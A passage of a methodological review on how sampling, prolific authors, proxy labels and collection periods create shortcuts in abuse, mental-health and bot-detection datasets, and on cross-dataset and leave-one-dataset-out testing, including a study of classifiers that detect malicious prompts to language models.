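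They also removed words from the corpus and repeated the cross-validation. Removing 25 topic words, picked by hand from the 100 words with the highest PMI, lowered macro F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Some of those terms had become cues for the label, with "WomenAgainstFeminism" associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. The 74.7 is probably still too high, because the cut-off at 100 words was arbitrary and other words from the same conversations remained in the corpus.

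Other datasets collected by topic had similar problems. In one, "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the best predictors of abuse, because its antisemitic posts repeated the claim that Jews control the media. Almost 80% of the posts containing the word "Jew" were abusive. In a dataset of comments from selected Facebook pages, ordinary Arabic first names predicted abuse.

*Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) describes a classifier that assigns sentences to symptoms of depression. Its training data contained no harmless examples, only sentences that expressed some symptom. The classifier reached a macro F1 of about 0.9 on similar sentences but gave confident symptom scores to tweets of sports banter. The test data had no such tweets either, so these errors did not lower the F1.

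To check a dataset collected by keyword search, a builder can compute the share of positive posts for each search term, read the PMI list for words unrelated to what the label means, and then label a few hundred new posts containing those words. The last step takes the most work and gives the most convincing evidence.

### How much of this is due to the sampling method

Wiegand and colleagues also concluded more broadly that how builders sample posts largely determines how biased and how difficult a dataset is. But their six datasets don't isolate the effect of sampling, because the posts also came from different platforms, including Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook, and different people labelled them under different rules.

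Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to separate the two influences. They took two very large labelled collections, one of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and one from the commenting platform Civil Comments. From each they drew samples of 20,000 posts in two ways: at random, and by searching for topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". Within a collection, then, the text source and the labelling rules stayed the same. They trained and tested a classifier on each sample by cross-validation, with these results for the abusive class:

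| Source | F1, random sample | F1, topic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Abuse was harder to detect in the topic samples, as in the 2019 comparison, but Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling strategy. They put the effect of sampling at about 1%, which is too low for every result except accuracy on Civil Comments. Macro F1, calculated from their class scores, differs between sampling strategies by 6.6 points on Wikipedia and 2.7 on Civil Comments. Switching the source changes it by 13 to 16 points, which still supports their conclusion. That effect includes any effect of the labelling rules, which also differed between the two collections.

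This is a good reason not to blame every difference between abuse datasets on keyword search, but it doesn't undermine the findings about football. Razo and Kübler scored each classifier on held-out posts from its own sample, where a shortcut would have raised the scores. The scores fell, which suggests that their topic words revealed little about the label. This is plausible, since only 6% to 9% of the posts they retrieved were abusive. In the Waseem and Hovy corpus, however, certain topics appeared almost only in abusive posts. Keyword search seems to create a strong shortcut when some searches return mostly abusive posts and others mostly non-abusive ones. Dataset builders can check for this by counting how many posts of each class each search returns.

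### A few prolific authors

Wiegand and colleagues found a second flaw in the Waseem and Hovy corpus. One account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written over 70% of the sexist ones. Even without account names, a classifier can use each person's favourite phrases and subjects to recognise their tweets. Two research groups had added author information to their classifiers and evaluated them only on this corpus, where that information was almost certain to help.

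Other counts differ a little, perhaps because researchers shared the corpus as a list of tweet IDs and some tweets have since disappeared. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) attributes 65% of the hate speech to two users and points out that both have tweets in the training and test sets, as any prolific author will when the split is random.

An author-disjoint split prevents it. The builder assigns authors, not posts, to the training and test parts, and each post follows its author. Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, argued for this kind of split. They also built a more varied dataset by adding hateful tweets from a corpus by Davidson and colleagues and keeping at most 250 tweets per user and class. Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, then compared the two kinds of split on all three datasets, using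 the same classifier throughout. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Dataset | Split by tweet | Split by author |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.3 | 61.1 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| Arango and colleagues | 82.0 | 75.7 |

By then Twitter had lost nearly all the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy corpus, so the first row covers only sexism. F1 for the sexist class fell from 70.7 to 37.8. Some of that fall comes from the classifier having fewer sexist tweets to learn from, rather than from its no longer being able to recognise authors, because putting a very prolific author in the test set removes a large share of the sexist tweets from the training set. Removing the same number of sexist tweets at random from the training set of an ordinary split would show how large this effect is.

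Whether an author's identity is a shortcut depends on the task. Platforms know who posts what, and people who post hate speech often do it again, so Chaudhry and Lease think a classifier should be allowed to use a person's history. They gave their classifier each author's 20 latest tweets. With the tweet-level split of the Waseem and Hovy corpus, macro F1 rose from 80.3 to 87.6, but with the author-disjoint split it rose only from 61.1 to 63.6. They object to the usual tweet-level split because it lets author history in by accident, and only for users with tweets in both the training and test sets.

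If the dataset records authors, counting each author's posts in each class is an easy way to see whether a few people dominate. If they do, researchers can also score the classifier on a split where no author appears in both the training and test data. A small difference between the two scores rules out only the problem of the classifier relying on who wrote a post, as a 2026 study of anxiety shows.

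### One forum per class

Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, took 143,497 posts from anxiety forums on Reddit, such as r/Anxiety, and as many from general forums such as r/AskReddit. The forum supplied the label. This is a proxy label, one that a builder infers from something easy to collect instead of from reading the post. A logistic regression with 13 features, covering sentiment, first-person pronouns and text form, reached an F1 of 89.3 on an author-disjoint split. A random split gave about 0.7 points more. The small difference is unsurprising, since the anxiety posts came from 86,880 people who mostly wrote one or two each. (The control posts had no consistent user identifiers, so it is unclear how the split kept their authors apart.)

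Each post's label here is the forum it came from, regardless of whose posts are chosen. The two pronoun features alone gave an F1 of 87.0, which Utsa takes as evidence of self-focused attention, a known feature of anxiety. But people go to r/Anxiety to describe their own experience and to r/AskReddit to ask strangers questions, so a healthy person would probably also write "I" more often in r/Anxiety.

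Utsa tested for reliance on keywords. Terms such as "anxiety" and "panic" occurred in 71.9% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the others, and masking them lowered performance by only 0.6 points. This small drop offers little reassurance, because the classifier's features don't record individual words other than pronouns. Masking "panic" could therefore affect it only indirectly, for example through the sentiment score.

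A comparison with 35 clinical interviews is better evidence. Nine of 12 features differed between distressed and other participants in the same direction as on Reddit, and three sentiment features differed significantly in both settings. The pronoun features, which were the strongest on Reddit, differed in the same direction in the interviews, but not significantly. The two measures of text length differed in the opposite direction. The interviews also measured depression, not anxiety. Comparing r/Anxiety with other forums where people tell personal stories would test the pronoun features more directly.

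Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025*, chose a comparison forum closer in topic to depression. For a competition on detecting depression early, they labelled 1,782 posts from r/depression as positive. Their 975 negative posts came from r/AdviceForTeens and from searches for words such as "sad" and "friendship". They assumed that these posts would be emotional but less indicative of depression. They also deleted both forums' names from the text, which removes the most obvious cue to the label.

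The two classes still differed in their comment threads. Posts from r/depression had 4.4 comments on average, while the negative posts the researchers had collected themselves had 23.9. To balance the data, the researchers then added 2,757 negative users from the organisers' files, which contained no comment threads. About three quarters of the negative examples therefore had no conversation, so a classifier could learn that a missing conversation means "not depressed".

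In the official test, which consisted of full conversations, their five systems found every depressed user but had a precision of only 0.17 to 0.24. This would happen if the systems treated conversations as a sign of depression, but it could also happen because a smaller share of the test users were depressed. Two other teams had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.11, so at most about 11% of the test users were depressed, compared with 32% in the training data. A drop in that share lowers precision even for a classifier without shortcuts. Comparing false alarms on held-out negative examples with and without threads would help distinguish these explanations.

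### Does the model use the platform?

Ajayi, Kachweka and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying*, explicitly deny that their model uses platform cues. They combined several public datasets into ten classes and fine-tuned MentalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on Reddit's mental health forums. It reached an accuracy of 0.92 and a macro F1 of 0.76 on a random held-out split. The check for this kind of dataset is to tabulate class against source:

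| Classes | From Reddit | From Twitter or Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, bipolar disorder, personality disorder, stress | Yes | No |
| Anxiety | No | Yes |
| Four kinds of cyberbullying | No | Yes |
| "Non-suicide" (ordinary posts by teenagers) | Yes | No |

No class comes from both columns. Ajayi and colleagues say the model's errors refute the idea that it learned to recognise the platform. It labelled only 2.3% of the mental health posts as cyberbullying and 1.5% of the cyberbullying posts as mental health, and it tended to confuse related conditions such as anxiety and stress.

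A model that recognised Twitter perfectly would rarely confuse cyberbullying with posts from Reddit, but it would still struggle to tell the Reddit conditions apart. Low confusion between the two groups therefore doesn't show whether the model learned the content of the posts or the platform they came from. Cleaning the text removed links, user mentions and punctuation, but post length could still reveal the platform, since Ajayi and colleagues describe the Twitter posts as shorter and the Reddit posts as longer and more narrative. They had two people relabel 300 posts, with good agreement, but this tests whether the labels are right, not how the model arrives at them.

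The anxiety class offers some support for their view. Its posts came from Twitter and Facebook, and the model still classified 89% of them correctly, so it can't be treating every tweet as cyberbullying. However, the test set contained only 80 such posts, and a model could get them right by first identifying tweets and then detecting anxious words.

Testing the trained model on posts from the table's empty cells would show whether it relies on content or platform. These posts are bullying on Reddit and suicidal, bipolar and ordinary posts on Twitter. People would label them without knowing the source, and the model would classify them without retraining. A model that relies on content should have roughly the same error rates as before, while one that relies on the platform would call many ordinary tweets cyberbullying and miss much of the bullying on Reddit. A first version of the test would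 take little work, because the original cyberbullying dataset includes tweets labelled as harmless, which the ten classes leave out.

### Diagnoses that users report themselves

Another common proxy label for depression is a statement such as "I was diagnosed with depression". Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media*, found 59 new English-language datasets published between 2019 and 2024. Twenty use such statements, 18 use manual annotation and only six use questionnaires. Nobody can verify the statements. The comparison users haven't mentioned a diagnosis, but their mental health is unknown.

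People who announce a diagnosis also differ from other people with depression, and a classifier can learn those differences. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) re-examined a widely used Twitter dataset from 2015. Experts had checked each statement of diagnosis, and the comparison group matched the depressed group in age and gender. Even so, the depressed group had unusually many fan accounts for Harry Styles and Demi Lovato and automatic tweets about new followers, while the comparison group had unusually many daily horoscopes. The fan accounts had entered the dataset through conversations about the mental health of young celebrities, a topic tied to the years of collection.

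The depressed users also wrote more about sex, drugs and family conflict. Harrigian and Dredze link this to willingness to disclose a diagnosis publicly, and warn that it makes the task close to topic classification.

They then looked at what the same people posted later. One of them read up to 30 tweets per person, those that had most increased the classifier's estimate of depression. In 2012–2015, 76% of the depressed group showed some evidence of depression, but by 2018–2021 this had fallen to 39%. Yet the ROC-AUC of classifiers trained and tested within each period fell only from 0.71 to 0.68. If the classifiers were detecting depression alone, one would expect a larger fall, so they may have been using more stable traits, such as a tendency to overshare. This evidence is only suggestive, because annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as evidence of depression, and 30 tweets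 may miss much of it.

Dataset builders can check proxy labels against clinical diagnoses. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) describes a comparison of three proxy labels with clinical diagnoses, in which the classifiers did well on data with the same proxy but poorly on diagnosed patients. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) recommends collecting clinical data for at least some participants to see how closely the proxy matches it. For the comparison group, Harrigian and Dredze recommend propensity matching. The builder estimates from interests, demographics and posting habits how likely each person is to be in the depressed group, then pairs each depressed user with a comparison user who has a similar probability. These precautions are still far from standard. In October 2026, *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour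 on Reddit* again listed proxy labels and the lack of a proper control group among the field's common limitations.

### Bot datasets and different collection periods

The most extreme cases come from bot detection, where classifiers often use account details as well as text. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) trained decision trees on 11 Twitter datasets, limiting each tree to at most four yes-or-no questions in a row to classify an account. Ten of the datasets had a published best result, and on seven of those the tree's accuracy was within about five percentage points of it.

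On cresci-2017, one of the most popular bot-detection datasets, checking only whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" separated bots from humans with an accuracy of 0.98. The best published result, from a deep neural network, was only about 0.02 higher. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which a program had replied to people who tweeted about earthquakes and asked them for details.

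Labelling rules can also create shortcuts. In twibot-2020, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account is enough to tell bots from humans with an accuracy of 0.82. The dataset's builders started from well-known users and followed their connections, so they collected many verified accounts. They automatically labelled all of these as human, but dropped other accounts if the annotators disagreed.

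In the caverlee-2011 dataset, the date an account was created helps predict whether it is a bot. Two questions, an important one being about this date, were enough to classify accounts with an accuracy of 0.91. The dataset's builders caught spam accounts over about eight months from December 2009. Twitter suspends such accounts quickly, so few of the bots they caught were more than a month old when collection began, while the human accounts had no such limit. Comparing the creation dates of the two classes reveals this at once. Deleting the date field may not be enough, because posts mention the news of their time, so it is safer to keep only the period that both classes cover.

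Hays and colleagues argue that the success of a simple rule on one dataset doesn't make bot detection a simple task, because the rules don't carry over to other datasets. They also trained larger models on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. In six of ten cases, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly) was between 0.52 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50. The best results, 0.83 and 0.84, were for two datasets that share accounts or collection methods with others.

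They also repeated a test that Torralba and Efros had run on images, which was to identify the dataset an example came from. A decision tree of at most four questions identified which of seven datasets a spam bot came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.14 for guessing. For instance, one group of spammers tweeted in Italian, and another liked other people's tweets. Each dataset apparently covers a narrow group of bots, so adding more datasets of the same kind may not help much.

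These datasets are still in use. *BotUmc* (2025) evaluates a new detector on datasets including cresci-2015 and twibot-2020, using their original splits. A three-question decision tree had already scored 0.98 on cresci-2015.

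## Testing on another dataset or platform

Counting posts by forum, author or search term shows which shortcuts a dataset contains. To find out how much a classifier depends on them, its builder can run a cross-dataset test, training it on one dataset and testing it on another collected separately. Wiegand and colleagues recommend this because accidents of collection are mostly specific to one dataset. The football commentators in the Waseem and Hovy corpus, for example, are unlikely to appear among the abusive posts of a second dataset, so a classifier that relied on them should do worse there.

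### Setting up the test

The builder must first choose a second dataset that is independent of the first. Using a different website is not enough if the two datasets share authors, search terms or collection methods. The bot classifiers described above did best on datasets that shared accounts or methods with the training data, so those scores are poor evidence that the classifiers would catch new bots.

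A pretrained model's earlier training data may also include the second dataset. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, fine-tuned four transformers on a collection of mental health posts and tested them on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with emotion labels. One of the four had already been trained on GoEmotions. It had the highest ROC-AUC on the Reddit comments, 0.703, but no advantage on Twitter. Pall and Yadav leave it out of their main results but count the runner-up, at 0.685, as independent, although that model was trained on a collection that includes GoEmotions. The other two models scored 0.645 and 0.637. Makers of large language models rarely publish their training texts, so the safest choice for testing these models is a dataset that appeared after their training ended.

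The next step is to map the labels of one dataset onto the other. Wiegand and colleagues reduced all their datasets to two classes, abuse and no abuse. This makes a single score possible, but it can create errors. In the Waseem and Hovy corpus, for example, the tweets marked as neither racist nor sexist include other kinds of abuse. After the merger these tweets count as "no abuse", so a classifier that recognises an ordinary insult among them is marked wrong. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, left the "neither" tweets out of their test set for this reason and scored each kind of abuse separately. A useful precaution is to label a hundred posts from the second dataset by the first dataset's rules. If a careful reader's labels match the existing ones only 80% of the time, a classifier is unlikely to do much better,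 with or without shortcuts.

Datasets can also share duplicates, because the same tweet can be in both and people copy jokes, spam and headlines across platforms. Exact copies are easy to match after converting the text to lower case and removing links and user names. Comparing short sequences of words catches most near-copies. Deleting the copies from the training data is better than deleting them from the test data, because every classifier is then tested on the same posts.

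Finally, the builder trains one classifier on each dataset, using the same model and settings, and tests each classifier on every dataset. Choosing settings by their score on the second dataset would spoil the test, because that dataset would have helped build the classifier. The results go into a table with a row for each training set, a column for each test set, and the in-dataset scores on the diagonal. Without those scores, a reader can't tell a hard test set from a classifier that transfers badly.

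### Six abuse datasets

Wiegand and colleagues published such a table for their six abuse datasets but left the diagonal blank. In the version here, the diagonal shows their cross-validation scores within each dataset, in bold. All figures are macro F1 out of 100. Each dataset is named after its first author, except "Wikipedia", which is a large set of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

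| Trained on | Wikipedia | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

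The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus scored 80.5 on that corpus and between 53.0 and 61.7 on other datasets. Putting every post in the larger class would score between 37 and 47, depending on the dataset, so the classifier had learned a little about abuse. On Founta's tweets, it beat that baseline by about a third as much as the classifier trained on those tweets did.

Comparing scores along a row can mislead because some test sets are easier than others. The Kumar classifier scored 70.4 on its own Facebook comments and 69.3 on Wikipedia comments, but the Wikipedia comments are much easier. A classifier trained on them scores 88.2, about 19 points higher than the Kumar classifier on the same comments. Comparisons within a column are usually fairer because they hold the test posts and their class prior fixed.

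By that standard, the Wikipedia and Founta datasets transfer to each other very well, even though one comes from Wikipedia's discussion pages and the other from Twitter. On Founta's tweets, the Wikipedia classifier scores 1.5 points below the classifier trained on Founta's data. On the Wikipedia comments, the Founta classifier scores 3.5 points below the one trained on Wikipedia. Founta's dataset and the Waseem and Hovy corpus both come from Twitter, yet classifiers trained on one and tested on the other scored only 64.8 and 60.9, so platform isn't the main difference between these datasets.

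Wiegand and colleagues point to two differences between the upper three datasets and the lower three. The builders of the upper three started with a roughly random sample and added more abuse, while the builders of the lower three chose topics or search terms where they expected abuse. The abuse in the upper three is also more explicit. Between 65% and 77% of their abusive posts contain a word from a list of abusive words, compared with 33% to 51% in the lower three. Transfer scores average 77 within the upper group and 58 within the lower group.

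The two differences go together in all six datasets, so the table can't show which matters more. Explicit abuse should transfer better even if no dataset had a shortcut, because "idiot" is an insult on every platform. Size is a less likely explanation for the grouping. Razavi's dataset is the smallest, with 1,525 posts, about a tenth as many as the Waseem and Hovy corpus, yet its classifier scored 72 and 73 on the other two datasets in its group.

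In the lower three columns, the best outside classifier for Warner's posts and for the Waseem and Hovy tweets was the one trained on Founta's dataset, and the best for Kumar's was the one trained on Wikipedia. If these datasets were hard only because their abuse is implicit, training on another dataset full of implicit abuse should have been good preparation, but it wasn't. Classifiers trained on the topic-sampled datasets seem to have learned mostly patterns peculiar to each dataset. Size may also play a part, since the Wikipedia and Founta datasets are by far the largest.

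It is also worthwhile to test transfer in both directions. Razavi's classifier scored 60.2 on Warner's posts, while Warner's scored 49.3 on Razavi's, so how much the two datasets seem to have in common depends on which test is run.

Wiegand and colleagues infer from the Waseem and Hovy classifier's low scores on other datasets that bias in the data caused its good in-dataset score. This is plausible because the classifier wrongly flags tweets about football and the corpus contains many tweets from a few prolific authors. But shortcuts may not explain the whole 20-point fall. The classifier also learned from the "neither" class to treat some ordinary insults as harmless, which is an error under the other datasets' labels.

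### Wikipedia's editing topics

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found a shortcut in the Wikipedia comments by looking at the harmless class, even though these comments did so well in that table. They used about 160,000 comments, of which 15,362 were toxic, meaning rude or hateful enough that someone might leave the discussion. To see what the comments were about, they ran a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. It treats each comment as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words, and estimates both from the words, without the labels. They chose 20 topics because, of the numbers they tried, 20 gave the most coherent word lists, and they assigned every comment to its most probable topic.

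They then read each topic's top words and sorted the topics by hand. Two were mixtures of general words such as "think" and "time". Seven involved profanity, personal attacks, or religions, nationalities and other identities that attract abuse. The remaining eleven were about running an encyclopedia, with words such as "page", "edit", "cite" and "copyright". These eleven topics contained 54% of all comments, including 58% of the normal comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. Based on the class sizes, about 3% of the comments on encyclopedia topics were toxic, compared with 17% of the rest.

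Talk of editing is therefore a good cue for "harmless" on Wikipedia, but hardly anyone on Twitter talks about editing articles. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko applied the same topic model to normal tweets from Founta's dataset, it placed only 21% of them in the encyclopedia topics. The true share is probably lower, since the model has to put every tweet in one of its 20 topics, even if none fits.

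They fine-tuned BERT on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets from Founta's dataset and from the Waseem and Hovy corpus. Macro F1 was high, at about 0.90, but accuracy differed greatly between classes, as the "All comments" column below shows. The other columns are for classifiers trained after deleting comments on encyclopedia topics.

| Tweets in the test set | Number | All comments | Normal encyclopedia comments deleted | All encyclopedia comments deleted |
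|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 27,150 | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 4,965 | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist (Waseem) | 3,430 | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist (Waseem) | 1,976 | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal (Founta) | 53,851 | 96% | 97% | 97% |

The classifier missed almost three quarters of the sexist tweets and two thirds of the racist ones. These misses barely affect macro F1 because 72% of the offensive tweets belong to Founta's "abusive" class, whose definition is close to that of toxicity on Wikipedia. Many of those tweets also contain plain profanity. The topic model put 12% of them in its most explicit topic, and the classifier labelled all of these correctly. But it correctly labelled only 26% of the few normal tweets in that topic.

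Accuracy also varied by topic, as one would expect if the classifier treated talk about editing as a sign that a tweet was harmless. In all four offensive classes, it did worst on tweets that the topic model had assigned to encyclopedia topics. It found 43% of the hateful tweets in those topics, compared with 65% in the general topics. For normal tweets, however, it was more accurate in the encyclopedia topics (99%) than in the general ones (95%).

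Deleting comments changes the training set's topics, but also its size and its ratio of toxic to normal comments, so Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tested size and ratio separately. To test the ratio, they kept all the toxic comments and varied the number of normal ones. Adding normal comments made the classifier better on normal tweets and worse on every offensive class, while macro F1 barely changed (0.896 with equal numbers of toxic and normal comments, 0.899 with the full dataset). Increasing the size from 10,000 to 30,000 comments at a fixed ratio made no difference on average.

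In another experiment, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained classifiers on one group of topics at a time, with equal numbers of comments from each group. The classifier trained only on encyclopedia topics found more of the offensive tweets than the others did, but wrongly flagged many more normal ones. Their explanation is that its normal training comments were nearly all about Wikipedia, so it tended to classify text unlike them as toxic.

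Deleting the normal comments on encyclopedia topics improved accuracy on all five classes. A change in the class ratio alone would have improved some classes and harmed others, so this is good evidence that the topics themselves mattered. The gains are only one to five points, though, and repeated training runs would help confirm the one-point gain on normal tweets. Deleting all comments on those topics, including the toxic ones, gave smaller gains and made the classifier slightly worse on racist tweets. But this method requires no labels, so a builder could discard the comments before paying anyone to read them.

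On held-out Wikipedia comments, macro F1 was 0.89 for all three classifiers. Deleting more than half of the dataset did not affect this score. The deletion did little to improve the detection of sexism, where accuracy rose from 26% to 30%. The low accuracy is probably due mostly to what the annotators counted as toxic and how little sexism the training comments contain.

### Depression on other platforms

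Mental health classifiers usually learn from proxy labels, so moving them to a new dataset can change both the platform and what the label means. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained classifiers to detect depression in individual users and tested them across platforms. They report a substantial loss in performance and several confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate how well such classifiers work. Their code repository, *emnlp 2020 mental health generalization* (2020), lists five datasets for the project, two from Twitter and three from Reddit.

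The problem remains even when the datasets come from one platform. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, compare three Reddit depression datasets, two of which are on that list. The three differ in which forums they include, how many years of posts they cover and how their builders decided who was depressed. A drop in a classifier's score from one dataset to another could come from any of these differences.

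Pall and Yadav's results show that scores can still fall sharply in 2026. Their classifiers labelled each post as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. Leaving out the model that had already been trained on GoEmotions, ROC-AUC was 0.983 to 0.987 on held-out posts from the training collection, 0.637 to 0.685 on Reddit and 0.596 to 0.611 on Twitter. Accuracy on Reddit was about 75% to 77%, which is lower than the roughly 81% that a program labelling every post normal would get, judging by the macro F1 of 0.224 they report for it.

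These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of platform cues. The Reddit and Twitter test sets had emotion labels, and Pall and Yadav converted sadness to depression, fear to anxiety and anger to stress. A classifier that identified depression perfectly would fail on many of these posts, because most sad people are not depressed. They acknowledge that the mapping is rough and tried merging the classes in other ways, but every version starts from the same emotion labels. Posts also average 118 words in the training collection and 14 to 19 in the test sets.

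They also fine-tuned each model further on a tenth of the new platform's posts (625 from Reddit or 286 from Twitter), which raised the ROC-AUC by 0.216 on average. The experiment can't show how much of this gain came from getting used to the platform, because the models also learned the new labels from those posts. Labeling a few hundred Reddit posts by the rules of the original collection would help, because the platform would change while the labeling rules stayed the same.

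### Proxy labels against clinical diagnoses

Testing a proxy label on a second dataset is most informative when that dataset has the real label. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) ran such a test for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. They built three Twitter datasets, each with a proxy that earlier researchers had used. The positive class in the first was people who followed the account of a schizophrenia support organisation, in the second people who had stated their diagnosis in a tweet, and in the third people whose statements two psychiatrists had read and judged genuine. Each dataset had a comparison group matched on language, number of posts, followers and accounts followed.

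The real labels came from 88 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 55 healthy volunteers, who handed over their Facebook or Twitter archives. Ernala and colleagues set aside 20 of the patients and 9 of the volunteers as a common test set, and trained a fourth classifier on the others. Every classifier used common words and phrases plus counts of word types, such as words for emotions. These are the ROC-AUC scores:

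| Training label | Positive / comparison users | Cross-validation | Patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 861 / 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| States a diagnosis | 412 / 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| States a diagnosis, judged genuine | 153 / 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 / 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier with the best in-dataset score did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20, much worse than guessing, means that it usually gave healthy volunteers a higher probability of schizophrenia than it gave patients. It recognised only two of the 20 patients.

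Its word weights suggest why. The words "mental", "health" and "illness" counted strongly towards schizophrenia, and swear words counted against it. These weights are reasonable for recognising followers of a support organisation, who include clinicians, carers and charities. Among ordinary users, however, the classifier flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked about using a phone in day mode because of being "mentally ill", and failed to flag a patient who swore a lot. The classifier trained on the psychiatrists' selection made a different kind of mistake, missing a patient who posted about travel and hobbies and never mentioned the illness.

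The test set of 29 people is too small to support all of these comparisons. With 20 patients and 9 volunteers, the AUC of a classifier that guesses has a standard error of about 0.12. The scores of 0.38 and 0.51 are therefore indistinguishable from guessing and from each other, and the apparent benefit of having psychiatrists check the statements could be luck. The score of 0.20 is 2.5 standard errors below 0.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All three scores are far below the cross-validation results.

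The more serious problem is that the platform also changed. The proxy datasets came from Twitter, while 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues compared average word representations to check whether the language was equivalent on the two platforms. The similarity between Facebook and Twitter posts was 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the volunteers, and they considered both high enough. But when a similar measure gave 0.907 between the followers and the patients, they treated it as a sign of a large difference. The volunteers' 0.84 is lower still, so it is weak evidence that their language was equivalent on the two platforms.

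The fourth classifier's score of 0.82 doesn't resolve this, because it is an in-dataset score. The classifier was tested on people recruited in the same way as those in its training data, mostly with posts from the same platform. Testing the proxy classifiers only on participants who shared their Twitter archives would have kept the platform constant, but just 15 patients and 23 volunteers had shared them. The study does show that a proxy classifier can score 0.95 in cross-validation and still fail completely on the people it was supposed to find.

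### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers often pool several datasets, hoping that the peculiarities of each will cancel out. They usually then test on random posts from the whole pool, so every source in the test set is also in the training set. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for instance, reports an F1 of 0.918 for MentalBERT on 19,800 posts and comments from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. It also reports a consistent drop when classifiers are tested on a platform other than the one they were trained on. The drop is the relevant result for a platform whose posts were not in the training data, because the F1 of 0.918 applies to new posts from sources that were.

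Leave-one-dataset-out testing answers this for a pool of K datasets. The builder removes dataset D_i, trains on the other K − 1 and scores the result on D_i:

score_i = M(f trained on all datasets except D_i, D_i),

where M is the chosen measure, such as macro F1. Repeating this for every i takes K rounds of training and gives K scores. It complements the train-by-test table. The table shows which datasets resemble each other, while leaving one out estimates how the pooled classifier would do on the next dataset to come along. Hays and colleagues tested their larger bot classifiers this way.

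The largest recent example comes from outside social media. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled 18 datasets of text sent to language models, about 105,000 examples, and trained classifiers to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. After two closely related datasets were merged, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could label prompts from those 11 datasets by recognizing their source, as it can in social media data. The main classifier was a logistic regression on numbers that a language model computes as it processes a prompt.

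Ordinary cross-validation on the pool gave a ROC-AUC of 0.996, which fell to 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. The chance that a random benign prompt was scored as more suspicious than a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison with features from three other language models and found gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points. These may be slight underestimates, because Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy in the leave-one-out test.

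The average hides large differences between datasets. For six datasets, Fomin could compare accuracy on an official held-out part with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The differences ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points, but the two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. Across all 17 datasets, accuracy on the left-out dataset ranged from 43% to nearly 100%. Some of the benign datasets were so easy that every classifier did well on them in both tests, which pulls the average gap towards zero. It is therefore worth publishing all K scores and looking at the worst first.

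ROC-AUC can't be calculated on a dataset with only one class. For an all-malicious dataset, the builder can report only the share of posts detected, and for an all-benign one, only the share falsely flagged. Fomin avoids this problem by pooling the predictions from all rounds into one ranking, which gives an AUC of 0.912. But each round has its own classifier, and a probability of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. The best cut-off varied widely between Fomin's rounds. A pooled AUC can therefore be lower partly because the classifiers' probabilities aren't comparable, even if each classifier ranks its own posts well.

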